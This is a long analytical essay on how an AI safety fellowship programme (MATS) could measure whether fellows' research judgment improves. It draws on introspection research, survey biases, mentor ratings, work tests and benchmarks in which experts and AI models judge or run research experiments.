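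Maier immediately asked how they had got the idea. Some answered that it had just dawned on them. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had earlier shown some of them another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of these people credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the reasoning behind their judgments. In their view, people who are asked what influenced them look for a plausible cause and report that. For example, a twirling weight seems a plausible source of the idea of tying a weight to a cord, but a slight movement of the cord doesn't. On this view, people will be right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible.

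In a fellowship, mentors, failed projects and peers are all plausible causes of a change in judgment. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to look for causes as big as the effects, so a fellow who feels that her judgment has been transformed may credit a famous mentor and overlook a remark at lunch. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, which is a reason to be cautious about essays written years later.

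People can also mistake an effect of liking or disliking someone for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They thought they disliked him because of these features, but their dislike was what made the features irritating. A fellow may likewise believe she likes her mentor because he improved her judgment, when she credits him with the improvement partly because she likes him.

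Critics have focused on another of these experiments, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected that position itself may not have been the cause. People may have looked from left to right and switched to each new pair if it was as good as the last, a rule that would have led them to the rightmost pair. A commentary published with the article adds that identical stockings give nobody a good reason for choosing one pair, so any reason people offered was bound to be wrong, which makes the experiment a poor test of introspection.

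Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an influence.

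The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. The team also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and they guessed 0.44 on average.

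Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an outsider and paid the outsider for accuracy. The outsiders did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that a self-report shows inside knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, and these self-reports met that condition. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, participants judged a job applicant and then reported what had influenced them. They were very accurate about what had affected their judgment of her intelligence, but so were outsiders who had only a summary of the possible influences. Both groups were very inaccurate about what had affected how much the participants liked her.

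Participants in the 2025 research had several advantages over a fellow describing what changed her mind last spring. They made simple choices, were told to notice how they were choosing, and reported straight afterwards. They also had to say only how they chose, not what had made them choose that way. A fellow may know that she now looks for a strong baseline first, but be wrong about where she learned to do it. Morris and colleagues leave it to future research whether people can report how an outside influence has changed how they choose.

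*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, has the same limit. It argues that sceptics have confused mental processes with their causes, and that only the processes are proper objects of introspection. If so, we can trust a researcher's account of how she decides, but the defence doesn't extend to claims about causes, such as "my mentor changed my judgment".

A researcher's confidence in her self-knowledge doesn't help much in judging whether her report is accurate, either. Accuracy in the 2025 studies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues found that nothing they measured, including answers to questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

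All this gives more reason to believe researchers who say criticism changed their judgment than those who say they learned by example. When Shlegeris told Kwa's team that its ideas weren't different enough to expect easy discoveries, Kwa heard an argument that he could later repeat and that really was a reason to leave. A fellow who learned by watching her mentor read graphs, or from months of conversation with colleagues, may have no argument to recall. She may leave out the true cause or replace it with one that seems more plausible. Reports will therefore tend to give too much credit to people who state their reasons aloud.

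MATS could easily adapt the comparison with outsiders by asking applicants what they expect to change a typical fellow's judgment, and asking fellows at the end of the program what changed theirs. If the two groups gave much the same answers, the fellows might still be right, but their reports would add little to what people already assumed.

### Remembering a different starting point

Even a fellow who is right about what changed her judgment has to remember what it was like before. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued persistently against their view. Most of the students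 who had supported busing came to oppose it.

Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. The former supporters recalled, on average, that they had opposed busing from the start. Nobody thought the discussion had changed their mind, and most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already believed. A control group recalled its original opinions accurately.

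Colleagues could change a researcher's taste in the same way. If she comes to share their view of which projects are worthwhile but thinks she always held it, she will report no change.

Memory can also exaggerate change. Michael Conway and Michael Ross found in 1984 that students who had taken a study-skills course recalled their earlier ability as worse than they had rated it at the time. Expectations may explain why memory erred in opposite directions in the two studies. Students have no particular reason to expect a discussion about busing to change their opinion, but people take a study-skills course to improve. If they remember starting lower than they did, they can conclude that the course worked even if their ability hasn't changed.

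A MATS fellow is more like the study-skills students. She competed for her place, perhaps left a job for it, and knows the programme exists to make her a better researcher, so she may well remember herself as more naive than she was. Some readers of Turner's retrospective thought he had done something similar when he dismissed so much of his successful doctorate as a mistake.

Hindsight can distort both what people remember and what they think they would have done. When MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have attended without a stipend. Rocket and colleagues warned that these alumni, unlike applicants, already knew how valuable the programme had been for them. The same caution applies when alumni say they wouldn't have learned as much anywhere else.

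The control group in the busing study, whose opinions had not changed, remembered their earlier opinions accurately. This is only somewhat reassuring here, because this section is about researchers whose judgment did change. It is safer to ask participants to rate themselves before the programme and keep their answers, as MATS did in winter 2023-24.

### A standard that moves

Comparing two self-ratings only works if the person uses the scale the same way both times. Suppose a fellow rates her research judgment at 5 in January and 5 again in March, so MATS records no improvement. But by March she has seen many more good and bad research decisions, and she now thinks she should have rated herself 3 in January. By her new standard, she has gained two points. Psychologists call this change of standard "response shift".

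Scholars in the summer 2023 MATS programme rated their understanding of the major alignment agendas higher, on average, at the end than at the start, but two rated theirs a point lower. MATS suggested that these two might have been inconsistent, since they couldn't see their earlier answers, or might have realised that they had understood less than they thought.

A former scholar suggested instead that the two scholars' understanding really had got worse. This person had concentrated on a few areas and read less widely because of MATS, and so thought it quite possible to finish with a poorer grasp of the field as a whole. Another suggestion was that scholars had forgotten things. A member of MATS staff found this plausible, because scholars gave their first rating just after a fast course designed to cover the whole field. But about a quarter of scholars attended none of the course's discussion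 groups and only around 15% attended all four, so this explanation depends partly on how much of the course the two had taken.

A scholar's self-rating could fall because she has forgotten material or because she has become stricter with herself. A short factual quiz at both times could have shown which. With only two scholars and a fall of only one point, ordinary inconsistency could also explain the whole change.

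One way to deal with response shift is to ask people at the end to rate both their present ability and their ability at the start. The fellow above would answer 5 and 3, presumably applying the same standard to each because she would be giving both ratings in March. But this brings back the problem with memory. Another fellow might have neither improved nor changed her standard. She also rated herself 5 in January, but she expects the programme to have worked, so she remembers starting at 3. In March she would also answer 5 and 3, the same as the fellow who improved by two points. Asking for both ratings together also makes it obvious which answers would flatter the programme.

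MATS could avoid relying on fellows' memory by asking them to rate the same imaginary researcher at the start and end of the program. She might, for example, have good ideas but take a month to abandon a failing one.

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the imaginary researcher | 6 | 4 |
| Fellow's rating of herself | 5 | 5 |

The description hasn't changed, so the fall from 6 to 4 suggests that the fellow has become stricter. She also used to rate herself a point below the imaginary researcher and now rates herself a point above, a gain of two points. Reading this as a gain assumes that she is as strict with herself as with other people. It is also still her own opinion of her judgment, and she could be sincerely and consistently wrong.

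### Who answers

Seventy-two alumni, 46% of the total, answered MATS's 2024 survey, so about 85 didn't. About 52 of the 72 put mentorship in the top two categories of value. The share among all alumni depends on how the others would have answered.

| Share of the 85 who would have agreed | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 72%, as among those who answered | 72% |
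| All | 87% |

Neither extreme is likely. A majority of all alumni valued mentorship this much if at least 27 of the 85 who didn't answer did too, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The lead of peers over mentors is less secure. Peers led by about seven people among those who answered, so the order would reverse if mentors led by eight among those who didn't.

Late replies are weak evidence about whether the alumni who didn't answer were different. Of the 72 alumni in the main results, one was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni in such work first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting them would have raised the share from 1.4% to 4.1%, but MATS noted that adding only these two would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. That objection is fair, and the numbers are tiny, but people who have moved away from AI safety may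 be slower to answer a survey about it, and some may never answer.

Some dissatisfied alumni did answer the survey, but their answers don't show how many others were dissatisfied. One described the experience as slightly negative overall because it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. Another thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

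The 2025 survey was opt-in, and MATS's analysis advises treating the answers as evidence about the upper limit of the programme's impact.

Published testimonials are even more selective. Programmes want positive ones because they need applicants and funding, and alumni have their own reasons to be positive. Some alumni credit MATS with a stronger résumé or a reference from their mentor. Saying publicly that the mentor taught them nothing would weaken the résumé and put the reference at risk. The published quotations can mislead even if everyone is honest, because people with lukewarm stories can decline to supply one.

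Recruiting pages can also quote a testimonial without the doubts that came with it. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that the programme had been the most significant event of their life, apart from reading a well-known series of essays. They added that their view of it might change after enough years. MATS published both parts, but a shorter advertisement would probably keep only the praise.

### Selection or training

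Even if every alumnus replied, the replies would all come from people MATS had chosen. On a sceptical view, programmes like MATS mainly find able people who would have improved anyway, and certify their ability to employers. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of the winter 2023-24 scholars had perfect scores on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. One critic suspected that mentors' ratings were rising because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted machine-learning skill, and had become good at connecting people with that skill to jobs.

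MATS staff disagree. They are confident that the programme has become better at finding, training and placing researchers, and they point to rising mentor ratings, job placements and programming scores, but stricter selection could raise all three even if training had not improved. Staff would also bet that MATS participants have much more impact on average than participants in SPAR, a remote programme that recently admitted about three times as many people. They acknowledge that the comparison has many confounders and suggest a long-term study of several programmes.

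Scholars' own estimates give staff some further support. In an optional survey, 17 scholars from summer 2023 compared MATS with what they would otherwise have done. Nine thought the alternative would have been somewhat less useful, and eight thought it would have been much less useful. But the other 43 scholars in the cohort didn't answer, and these 17 had to guess how the alternative would have gone.

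A better test would compare applicants who barely got in with applicants who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a large difference in their later judgment would probably be due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Rocket and colleagues describe applicants MATS narrowly rejects as generally quite talented, which makes them a suitable comparison.

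For the 2026 program, MATS scored applicants for research based on experiments by weighting research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Roughly the top 600 applicants could then apply to particular mentors, who made about 120 offers. The 590th and 610th applicants were presumably about equally able, but most people just above the cutoff didn't get a place either, so the cutoff isn't very useful for comparing similar people who did and didn't get a place.

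Suppose 8% of people just above the line got a place, nobody just below it did, and a place improves judgment by one point on a ten-point test. The average score just above the line would then be only 0.08 points higher than the average just below. With 100 people on each side and a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the difference would be 0.28 points, so the programme's benefit would be too small to detect.

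MATS would learn much more by using the mentors' own rankings to compare the last person each mentor offered a place with the first person that mentor turned down. If about 100 mentors each supplied one such pair, the standard error would still be about 0.28 points, but nearly everyone in the first group would have attended and almost no one in the second would have, so a one-point benefit would be easy to see.

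The mentor preferred one person in each pair, so some of the difference might have existed before the programme. MATS could estimate how much by also comparing the first and second people each mentor rejected. It would have to track waitlisted applicants who later got in, and probably pay rejected applicants to take the test. Some rejected applicants would have joined other programmes in the meantime, which would make MATS look less effective than if they had received no training. But the comparison with other programmes is the one that matters to an applicant with two offers.

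The result would apply to borderline applicants, and the strongest applicants might gain more or less than those on the borderline. It would also measure the effect of the whole programme, so it couldn't show whether the mentor, the project or the peers had made the difference. To find that out, we would still depend partly on what fellows say.

### What makes a report more credible

A report is more credible if it names an episode, such as a particular conversation and the plan the researcher dropped after it, because other people can check it. When Kwa described which side projects he thought Soares had approved, Soares could answer that he remembered the exchange differently. If Kwa had said only that Soares changed how he thought about research, nobody could have disputed it. Vivid detail alone does not make a report credible. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, described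 thinking of someone swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees, but left out the moving cord.

A report is also easier to trust if the researcher mentions other possible causes without being asked. Kwa volunteered that the whole field had become more concrete during his year with Soares. Another researcher, who spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, believed it had encouraged deeper thinking afterwards but found it hard to assign specific credit. Such reports are less useful as advertising, and the researchers who give them have at least considered how they might be wrong.

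A record made at the time protects against revised memories. The most useful records begin before the influence, with a plan and the reasons for it, so that a reader can see what changed. Kwa's journal, for example, includes his case for working on circuits as well as his later doubts. A record is less helpful for identifying what caused the change. Maier questioned people moments after they solved the problem, and most still didn't mention the hint.

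The most persuasive thing a researcher can add to such a report is a later decision that they would once have made differently. Suppose a fellow says her mentor taught her to drop failing projects sooner. She used to give them two months. When he is no longer there to advise her, she drops one after two weeks, even though she had been counting on getting a paper from it. Colleagues can confirm that decision, so the evidence for it doesn't rest on her memory alone. The project may still have been a good one, or she may have learned to stop sooner from someone else. But if she stopped because she asked herself the question her mentor always asked, and he had recommended the project, she has probably learned more from him than his opinions about particular projects.

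## Attempts to measure research judgment in alignment programmes

A programme with a hundred fellows can't wait years to see which projects each of them drops. MATS has tried quicker ways to assess people. It has asked mentors to rate fellows, paid alumni to grade research plans, and tested applicants on a made-up research problem. But it hasn't published two scores for the same person on any of these measures, so its published results don't show whether anyone's judgment improved. Other researchers have recently tested experts and AI models in ways that a programme could adapt.

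### Mentor ratings

Halfway through the winter 2023-24 programme, mentors rated their scholars on the same 10-point scales the scholars used to rate themselves. The average for taste was 7.2, a little below 8, the score for a scholar who could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. Mentors gave this rating only once, so the ratings do not measure how much a scholar's taste had improved since the programme began.

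Rocket and colleagues found that mentors tended to rate scholars higher than scholars rated themselves. For this comparison, they estimated each scholar's self-rating at the halfway point by averaging her self-ratings from the start and the end. That works only if scholars improve steadily. If a scholar's self-rating rose from 5 to 7 in the first month and then stayed there, the estimate would be 6 instead of 7, and her mentor would look more generous than he was.

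MATS reports that the average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in the next four cohorts. Over roughly the same period, MATS became much more selective. Stricter selection may not have produced better fellows, or later fellows may have been better but mentors also expected more of them, in which case ratings from different years are not on the same scale. Either way, these four cohorts give little support to the MATS staff who cite rising mentor ratings as a sign that the programme has improved.

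### One impression or four abilities

Mentors in those four cohorts rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (presumably commitment to reducing the risks from AI), but not on taste. A mentor could reward good judgment under research execution, but could give the same score to a fellow who had skilfully carried out the mentor's idea.

In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, MATS also looked for a single score that would explain as much as possible of the variation in all four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, the best such score would explain about 25% of the variation, and if they were identical, it would explain all of it. The best score explained between 60% and 69%, depending on the cohort, and each cohort had 76 to 106 fellows. A correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between each pair of ratings would produce this result.

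MATS attributes this to the halo effect. A mentor who is delighted with a fellow's hard work and clear updates may give her an 8 for knowledge of AI safety because she seems like an 8 in general, without thinking about what she knows.

But the same pattern would appear if good researchers were good at everything. A fellow who learns quickly might run better experiments and also read more of the literature. Mission alignment contributed almost as much to the common score as domain skill did, which is harder to explain this way, because a person can care a great deal about AI risk and be a poor programmer. Perhaps committed fellows work harder and so become more skilled.

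Ratings from two mentors who know the same fellow could help to show whether high scores for both execution and knowledge reflect her abilities or one mentor's general view of her. If the first mentor's execution score predicts the second mentor's knowledge score about as well as it predicts the knowledge score he gave her himself, she is probably good at both. If it predicts his own knowledge score much better, his overall impression or generosity has probably influenced both of his scores. MATS has more than one evaluation for some fellows, but its analysis averages them.

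The analysis also gives some evidence that mentors distinguish between abilities. A second underlying score explained 21 to 23% of the variation in every cohort, much more than either of the remaining two. MATS doesn't identify what this second score represents and warns against reading much into it because there were so few fellows.

Mentors' ratings of fellows are hard to predict from applications. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in overall ratings in three cohorts. MATS suggests that much depends on what happens after admission, such as the project and how well the mentor and fellow suit each other. Another possible explanation is that different mentors would give the same fellow quite different scores.

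### What employers want from mentors

Employers interviewed by MATS in 2025 about their talent needs asked for better mentor evaluations. They said they found ordinary academic references nearly useless because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS reports that a standard evaluation from a known AI safety researcher could greatly reduce employers' uncertainty if it covered research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. Employers also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

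A separate box for taste would help only if mentors could judge taste separately. Once employers were reading the forms, mentors who want their fellows to find jobs would also have a reason to rate them generously. It might be better to ask mentors about particular decisions, such as which experiment the fellow proposed that the mentor would not have thought of, which of the mentor's suggestions the fellow was right to reject, and what the fellow last stopped working on without being told to. A mentor who can't answer these questions has little basis for giving the fellow a 9. If mentors answered them in both the third week and the last, MATS would also have some evidence of whether the fellow's judgment had changed.

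### Graded research plans

In winter 2023-24, MATS scholars each wrote a research plan, which MATS alumni marked out of 100. A plan could earn up to 20 points for its account of the danger the research addressed, 40 for its theory of change, and 40 for its planned activities and outputs. The median mark was 76.

More than half of the points for the MATS assignment went to the case for doing the research. MATS had modelled the assignment on the application form of a grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, so a good mark may partly reflect skill in writing grant applications. Scholars also had help; one mentor said that a research manager had helped a scholar write various reports because the manager knew better what the readers expected.

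Later cohorts wrote similar plans, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the marks with mentor ratings and later publications.

| Cohort | Fellows with a plan mark and a mentor rating | Correlation with mentor rating | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Eighth | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Ninth | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With a correlation of 0.23, if we pick two fellows at random, the one with the better plan will also have the higher mentor rating about 58% of the time. At 0.06, this falls to about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. MATS describes the correlation as decreasing, but with fewer than 100 fellows in each cohort, the entire drop could be due to chance.

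MATS suggests that the correlations between plan marks and mentor ratings may be low because the newest marking scheme rewards something mentors don't look for, such as reducing AI risk, because the samples are too small, or because plans and ratings capture different real qualities. It concludes that mentor ratings are the cleaner measure of how well a fellow did. The correlations don't support that conclusion, because they would be just as low if the plan marks were accurate and the ratings mostly reflected how much mentors liked their fellows.

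Publication records don't settle whether the plan marks measure research judgment. The ninth cohort finished in March 2026, about two months before the analysis, so few of its fellows would have had time to publish. Fellows in the seventh cohort had longer, but their plan marks were hardly any better at predicting who published. Publication is also an imperfect measure of judgment, because a fellow can publish because her mentor had a good idea or fail to publish because she rightly dropped the project in her plan.

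### A taste test for applicants

The test MATS gave to applicants for summer 2026 comes closest to measuring judgment directly. In a two-part exercise called the nanobot scenario, applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors could choose whether to use it, and 393 applicants for experimental research took it.

MATS then checked whether the scores predicted which applicants mentors would rank as people they might take. It reports the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom nobody ranked. A useless test gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The taste test got 0.63, and the score MATS had already given each application got 0.62 for the same people.

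With an AUC of 0.63, the work test scores of ranked applicants and other applicants overlap a lot. According to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, ranked applicants averaged 54.2 and the others 50.4, and a quarter of the ranked applicants scored below 49.9.

Test scores and application scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test seems to measure something the application score misses. If the two are independent and both have bell-shaped distributions, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.68. Scores on the test's two parts had a correlation of 0.64, so the results are not just noise. But an applicant who writes well would probably do well on both parts, and so would one who got help from an AI model.

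MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their scores were remarkably good.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Scores alone did not distinguish these applicants from the top group, and MATS may have missed others who used AI more carefully. AI use would be a serious problem for measuring improvement, because a fellow who retook the test after the programme might score higher only because she had a better model. Supervising the test would fix this. But researchers now use AI in their daily work, so MATS would also have to decide whether to measure a fellow's judgment alone or the decisions she makes with her usual tools.

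Flagged applicants probably lowered the AUC a little, since they scored high but mentors rarely ranked them. MATS says that mentors disregarded the scores of flagged applicants, which suggests that mentors could see the results when they ranked people. If so, the test may predict their choices partly because they trusted it, which would have raised the AUC.

The comparison also put the application score at a disadvantage. Applicants who took the test had better application scores than those who didn't, so scores varied less within the group being compared. Among all applicants for experimental research who reached that stage, the application score's AUC was 0.68.

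A more basic problem is that mentors rank people they have not yet worked with, so a test that predicts rankings may not predict how mentors rate the same people later. Scores on MATS's programming test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, better than the taste test predicted rankings, but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of those admitted once they were fellows. This may be partly because most fellows had high programming scores, which left little variation to predict ratings with. When MATS published its analysis in May 2026, it had no mentor ratings yet for the fellows who had taken the taste test. Even if the taste test does predict those ratings, one sitting before the programme can't measure how much a fellow improved during it.

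### Comparing proposals without knowing which came first

Fellows could write a short research proposal in their first week and another in their last, both on subjects outside their own projects. Experts would then judge which is better without knowing which came first. Researchers have scored doctoral students' proposals in a similar way. Before the experts read the fellows' proposals, somebody would have to remove clues to the date, such as a reference to a paper published during the programme.

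Finding reliable experts would be harder. When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to judge proposals, they recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new conditions. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. More time would probably have prevented some misreadings. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

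Adding a second opinion didn't help by itself. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores of two researchers, agreement with other researchers was 57%, compared with 59% for one researcher who felt confident. Agreement after discussion was 68%, but that figure covers only the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher still felt confident.

Suppose all 60 fellows in a cohort improve, and a single expert recognises the better proposal 62% of the time, the accuracy estimated earlier from these researchers' agreement. The experts would prefer the later proposal for about 37 fellows, compared with 30 if nobody had improved, but luck alone could easily account for four of the extra seven. Using only confident judgments made after discussion might raise accuracy to 80%, but it would leave only about 11 fellows. The experts would prefer the later proposal for about nine of them, compared with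 five or six by chance. Both results would be suggestive at best, so MATS would need more fellows or several proposals from each.

It would also need to confirm that fellows had written the proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals written by an AI model in a real selection round for a research fellowship, without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed, and the proposals ranked 37th and last out of 74.

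### Agreement with several experts

Judging proposals takes less time than writing them. Baig and colleagues assembled 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, felt confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues report 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

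A fellow could judge half of these pairs in her first week and the other half in her last, and be scored on how often she agreed with the experts. Another expert would score about 77%. With 46 pairs each time, chance alone would typically change her score by about 10 percentage points, so the results would be weak evidence of whether any one fellow had improved. The average for 60 fellows would be much more precise, especially if half of them judged the two sets in the opposite order.

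If a participant's mentor judged the same pairs as she did, MATS could see whether her judgments had moved closer to his or to those of researchers in general. Testing her on experiments with known results would show whether she had also become more accurate.

| Agreement with her mentor | Agreement with other experts | Accuracy about results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | No change | She has learned her mentor's preferences |
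| Rises | Rises | No change | She has learned the field's preferences |
| No change | No change | Rises | She has learned something that they haven't |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Her judgment has improved, and the experts' judgment is worth learning |

### Predicting which idea will work

Experts can be bad at predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs of competing methods from published AI papers. The researchers had to say which method in each pair had done better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. Majority votes within the groups picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

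Wen and colleagues also calculated that using only the most accurate researcher on each topic would have given 60.0% accuracy. This figure is inflated because they identified these researchers from the same answers, and one person in a group of five will often do well by luck. A language model they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs scored 64.4%.

The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had answered by coin toss. The chance figure is that high because each person's own answer counts towards the majority. Wen and colleagues compare the 75.1% to agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. The majority's answers were no more accurate than chance.

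If experts score at chance, the same test can't show that a fellow is becoming more like an expert. The result also counts against Nanda's argument that a mentor's verdict can save months of work, because a verdict that is right half the time gives the learner no information. But the evidence is limited, since with only 45 pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Mentors also usually have more than nine minutes, and they often have to judge whether a question is worth asking rather than which of two methods will score higher.

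People have done better on other questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a test in which people predicted advances in AI from packets of evidence. They answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions and 67.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o, an older language model. Many of the advances had already happened when they took the test. Participants were told to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may still have helped them.

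MATS would therefore have to find questions on which experience helps. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had 48 editors and board members of management journals and 174 junior scholars judge research pitches. MATS could similarly give a trial set of questions to senior researchers and beginners, and keep the kinds on which the senior researchers did better. It would also need to make sure that people took the test seriously, because fellows rushing to finish a paper in their last week might otherwise appear to have got worse. In the 2026 study, junior scholars who spent less than a minute on each pitch averaged 25.3% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for the others, although this difference could be chance.

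There are plenty of questions for testing research judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results. But fellows might remember published results or look them up, so it would be safer to use unpublished experiments from other fellows' projects. If a hundred fellows each supplied two experiments, there would be enough for one test at the start of the next programme and another at the end.

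### Running the experiments that people propose

A researcher also has to think of experiments, and someone who predicts other people's results well may still propose dull experiments. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* describes a cheap exercise that could test the ability to propose good ones. It gives an AI model the main finding of a safety paper, hides the follow-up experiments and asks the model to propose them. With up to 64 guesses each, several models together recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. A fellow's score on this exercise could therefore depend more on the paper than on her judgment. One researcher objected that authors could often have justified several other directions, so a fellow might also lose marks for a good idea that the authors didn't have.

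Running the experiments a researcher proposes would be a fairer test of her judgment. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six AI models this way, using seven recent papers. After reading a paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each result would pass a preset threshold, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate AI agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. A programme that attempted every proposed experiment would also find out when a mentor had wrongly rejected an idea.

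Kanke found that a model's top choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that independent AI judges valued most. But he found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. A programme should make the same comparison for fellows. If a fellow's top choice is usually no better than the first idea she had, her ranking shows little judgment.

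A programme that rewarded passing could penalise whoever set a stricter test. Four models tested the same claim, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had set the passing threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A programme that rewarded only accurate predictions would encourage fellows to propose experiments with obvious results, so independent judges would also have to rate the value of each experiment.

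Each of Kanke's experiments could use one GPU for at most 45 minutes. With the same limit, if 60 fellows each proposed five experiments at the start of a programme and five at the end, running them all would take at most 450 GPU hours. But many important questions in alignment can't be tested in 45 minutes.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) allowed up to 40 hours of GPU time for each attempt at a larger problem, such as improving the data used to train a language model. The person or model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and an AI agent wrote all the code. A weak programmer could therefore do well through good judgment, which would be hard to see in a mentor's rating of research execution. Performance was measured by the GPU time needed to reach a given result. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as good.

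Twenty-four human experts worked on eight problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard. The best AI model was 2.3 times as efficient. But Jaffe and Sherburn found from the records that the strongest experts were better than the models at deciding whether a result meant anything. These experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. They also usually changed one thing at a time. A programme could look for both habits in a fellow's ordinary work, in the first month and again in the last.

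Testing 60 fellows twice with the full exercise would cost about $1.1 million, since a human attempt cost $9,123 on average. Results varied greatly between problems, so half the fellows would have to start with one problem and half with another.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the problem, so the exercise doesn't test whether a person can choose one. It also provides a clear score to improve, which alignment researchers often lack. When they hid the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of two AI models fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could have been chance. People might find working without the scoring method just as hard, and a fellow who learned to work well without a score might not show that skill on the standard version.

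None of these measures directly tests whether a fellow knows when to abandon a project. A programme could test this by showing her the records of a real project, one week at a time, and asking after each week whether she would continue and what result would change her mind. The records would have to come from finished projects, because nobody knows how an abandoned one would have turned out.

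## What studies of doctoral students found when they tested skill

Researchers who study doctoral education have published scores for the same person's work at two different times, which no alignment programme has done. David Feldon of Utah State University leads the group behind most of this work. Feldon, Maher and Timmerman (2010) argued in *A call for performance-based data in the study of STEM graduate education* that research on doctoral training relied too much on reports from students and instructors, and should use data on students' actual performance. In the group's own studies, the scores often conflicted with what both students and mentors reported.

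### Mentors and students against the rubric

Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) asked science and engineering students and their faculty mentors about the students' strengths and weaknesses as researchers. Their paper, *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, compares both accounts with independent ratings of research proposals the students had written. The group's rubric has about ten criteria, including setting a study in context, framing testable hypotheses, designing the experiment, analysing data, drawing conclusions and recognising limitations.

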